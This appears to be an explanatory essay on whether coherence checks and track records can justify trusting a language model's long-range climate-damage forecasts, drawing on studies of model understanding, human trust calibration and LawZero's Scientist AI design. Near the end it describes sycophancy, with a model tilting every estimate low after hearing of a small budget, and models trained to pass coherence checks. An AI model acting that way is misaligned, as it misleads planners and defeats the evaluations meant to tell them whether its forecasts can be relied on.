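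"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts and then use them. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples they were shown, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

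Newer models probably fail less often, but their mistakes still differ from people's, which is all the argument requires. In late 2026, Kelly and colleagues found that the best models could not consistently answer some questions that most people find easy.

Test scores are still useful within limits. According to the paper, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same pool. That inference doesn't extend to the planners' thirty-year estimates, because no questions with known answers come from the same pool as those estimates.

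A model can do well on coherence checks without being accurate on other subjects, just as a student can do well on an exam without understanding the material. Superforecasters did well on unrelated probability problems, perhaps because working carefully and considering contrary evidence help people both solve such problems and forecast. A model may become coherent in a way that doesn't improve its forecasts on other subjects, for example by learning the usual spread of stock returns.

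### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

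For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They seem to have treated most questions as unrelated, which is a sensible default. To get more informative data, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs. The model predicted that a wrong answer changes people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time.

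When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. After Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved a problem about consumer spending, participants became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also worked out which positions three football players held after swapping, then failed on an almost identical problem.

Because people decide which questions to give a model, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first is limited to arithmetic will use it only for that, and it will always be right. A user who assumes the second can do all mathematics will also give it single-variable calculus. If the three subjects come up equally often, it will be wrong a third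 of the time.

They then compared people's predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user would rely on a model that was more likely than not to be right, but worst when a user would require 99% confidence. At the 99% level, the score for this match depends almost entirely on how sceptical people are about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, which made people more confident about its other answers, including the wrong ones. However, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so their order may be due to chance.

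*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how trust changes with experience. In the study, 240 people used one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. Each additional 10 percentage points in people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the system was 90% accurate would therefore start planning a trip with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who believed it was 60% accurate.

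Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a user who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably carry over some trust from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task, which therefore seems too strict. The greater danger is that people are slow to correct the estimate they carry over. Within each task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' theorem required. The planners would get no feedback on climate damage for decades, so nothing would correct the trust they had carried over from elections.

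People also expect models to behave like people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.

This habit may not always affect what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to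 chance. Participants did lower their stated expectations of AI more after errors on easy diagrams. But they had watched the tool do the same kind of task that they later used it for, so they had to extrapolate much less than the planners did.

### Running the checks in the unverified area

The planners don't have to extrapolate coherence from elections to climate, because they can run the checks on climate damage itself.

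Paleka and colleagues did this for events up to the start of 2028. They generated 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 300 checks for each of their ten rules. They tested only GPT-4o, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its answers broke the conditional, double conditional and "but" rules on 58% to 66% of the checks, and the other seven rules on 7% to 49%. Those first three rules had been among the most informative about accuracy on events in 2024.

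Paleka and colleagues call such results the best available proxy for comparing long-range forecasters, but add that "many caveats apply". No model can have memorised the outcomes, but developers could train one on the checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in future versions. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether coherence predicted accuracy over three years, if they have saved the models' forecasts.

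Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's stock return two, five and ten years away. The average sure profits on these questions were 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the 0.002 for the next day. But incoherence did not increase between two years and ten, which suggests that distance in time was not the main cause. The long-range prompt was also more complicated, because it told the model to consider only that one day's return, not the return over the intervening years, and to assume that the stock would still be listed. Extra text had made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent in other experiments too.

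A single day's stock return ten years from now is also an unusually easy long-range question. The range of likely returns is about the same as for tomorrow, so a forecaster can give sensible probabilities without knowing anything about the next decade. Coastal damage over thirty years depends on what happens during those years, so low incoherence on the stock questions would be little reason to trust a model's climate forecasts.

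The planners would need to write their own checks. For example, they could ask separately for the chance that the sea will rise by more than 30 centimetres, the chance of damage above $1 billion if it does, and the chance of both. If the model answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, it has broken the rule for conditional probability, because the third answer should be 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.42. The planners can use such gaps to decide which estimates to examine first.

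They could also check whether the model's estimates of the expected cost of damage to homes, roads and harbours add up to its estimate of the expected total. They would have to ask for averages, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total.

### A system designed to be coherent

Some researchers want to build coherence into a model instead of testing for it afterwards. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

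Developers would first convert the training text to separate claims from facts. They would record most sentences as claims by a particular source, and count only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence as observed facts. Training would then push the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from its starting assumptions and all the data. These probabilities are coherent by definition, so removing contradictions is part of the training. Training would not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

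The Predictor could answer a question directly, but Bengio and colleagues expect such answers to be "potentially incoherent". Instead, a second component, the Explainer, could propose relevant statements whose truth is unknown. The Predictor would estimate how likely each statement is and what would follow from it, then average the results. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the Predictor rated the risk of harm from giving it as too high.

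Potash tested whether current models, which have had no such training, already reach the same answer by both methods. The two most coherent models did, to within about 2 percentage points on average. Potash warns that a system combining the other models' judgments would inherit contradictions that repeated sampling can't remove. Averaging over unknowns did not reliably make the models more accurate. It lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's average error from 0.73 to 0.66 in log-odds but raised Claude Haiku 5.5's from 0.50 to 0.64.

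Separating claims from facts could help with one of the planners' main worries. If a thousand documents repeat the same low figure for sea-level rise, an ordinary model may adopt it. The Predictor would treat the documents as evidence that people believe the figure, and look for the best explanation of that belief. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on assumptions that still need testing, including that the Predictor will learn to judge facts in fields where its data contain mostly claims.

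Their paper sets out requirements and proofs but does not test a working system, and the proofs do not guarantee correct answers about the world. The posterior can be wrong if the starting assumptions are bad or there are too few data, and the results on accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. Data on coastal damage thirty years ahead will be scarce, so a well-built Predictor should give a wide range of possible damage. That would be more useful to the planners than a precise figure that happened to be consistent with the model's other answers.

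### What a pass leaves open

Even a pass on climate damage rules out some kinds of unreliable model much better than others. Suppose that 80% of unreliable models contradict themselves and have a 0.05 chance of passing, while the other 20% are consistently mistaken and have a 0.8 chance. Overall, 20% of unreliable models then pass, as in the earlier example. The next table shows what happens if the model passes once, and if it then either passes a second set of similar checks or has a good record on recent storm damage. It assumes that a reliable model has a 0.8 chance of such a record, that an unreliable model of either kind has a 0.3 chance, and that the results are independent within each kind of model.

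| Kind of model | Before any checks | After one pass | After a second pass | After one pass and a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Unreliable, contradicts itself | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Unreliable, consistently mistaken | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Passing one coherence check almost rules out that the model is confused, but slightly raises the probability that it is consistently wrong. More checks of the same kind barely reduce that risk. The model's record on storm damage is a fairly weak test, but it helps more because a consistent mistake can still lead to bad forecasts.

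A model can be consistently mistaken because all its answers rest on the same false premise, such as a sea-level figure that is too low. Its answers can also all be biased in the same direction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people leads to problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the planners mention that their budget is small, the model might give a low estimate for every kind of damage, and the estimates would still be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors should be rare in a Predictor whose training never rewards them, but that argument does not cover ordinary assistants. A developer may also have trained the model to pass coherence checks, which would make a pass less informative.

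The planners can look for a false premise by asking the model for the figures behind its estimates, such as the rate of sea-level rise and the cost of rebuilding a house, and comparing them with measurements and published projections. To check whether a hint about their budget swayed the answers, they can repeat the questions with the opposite hint, or with none.

A record of accuracy has to come from questions that are as close as possible to the real one but can be answered soon. These could be about insurance losses on the same coast next winter, or about flood damage in storms that happened after the model's training data ended. A good record on these questions would not test the long-range part of the estimate. The sea rises very little in a year, so a model could forecast next winter's losses well and still be badly wrong about sea level in 2056.
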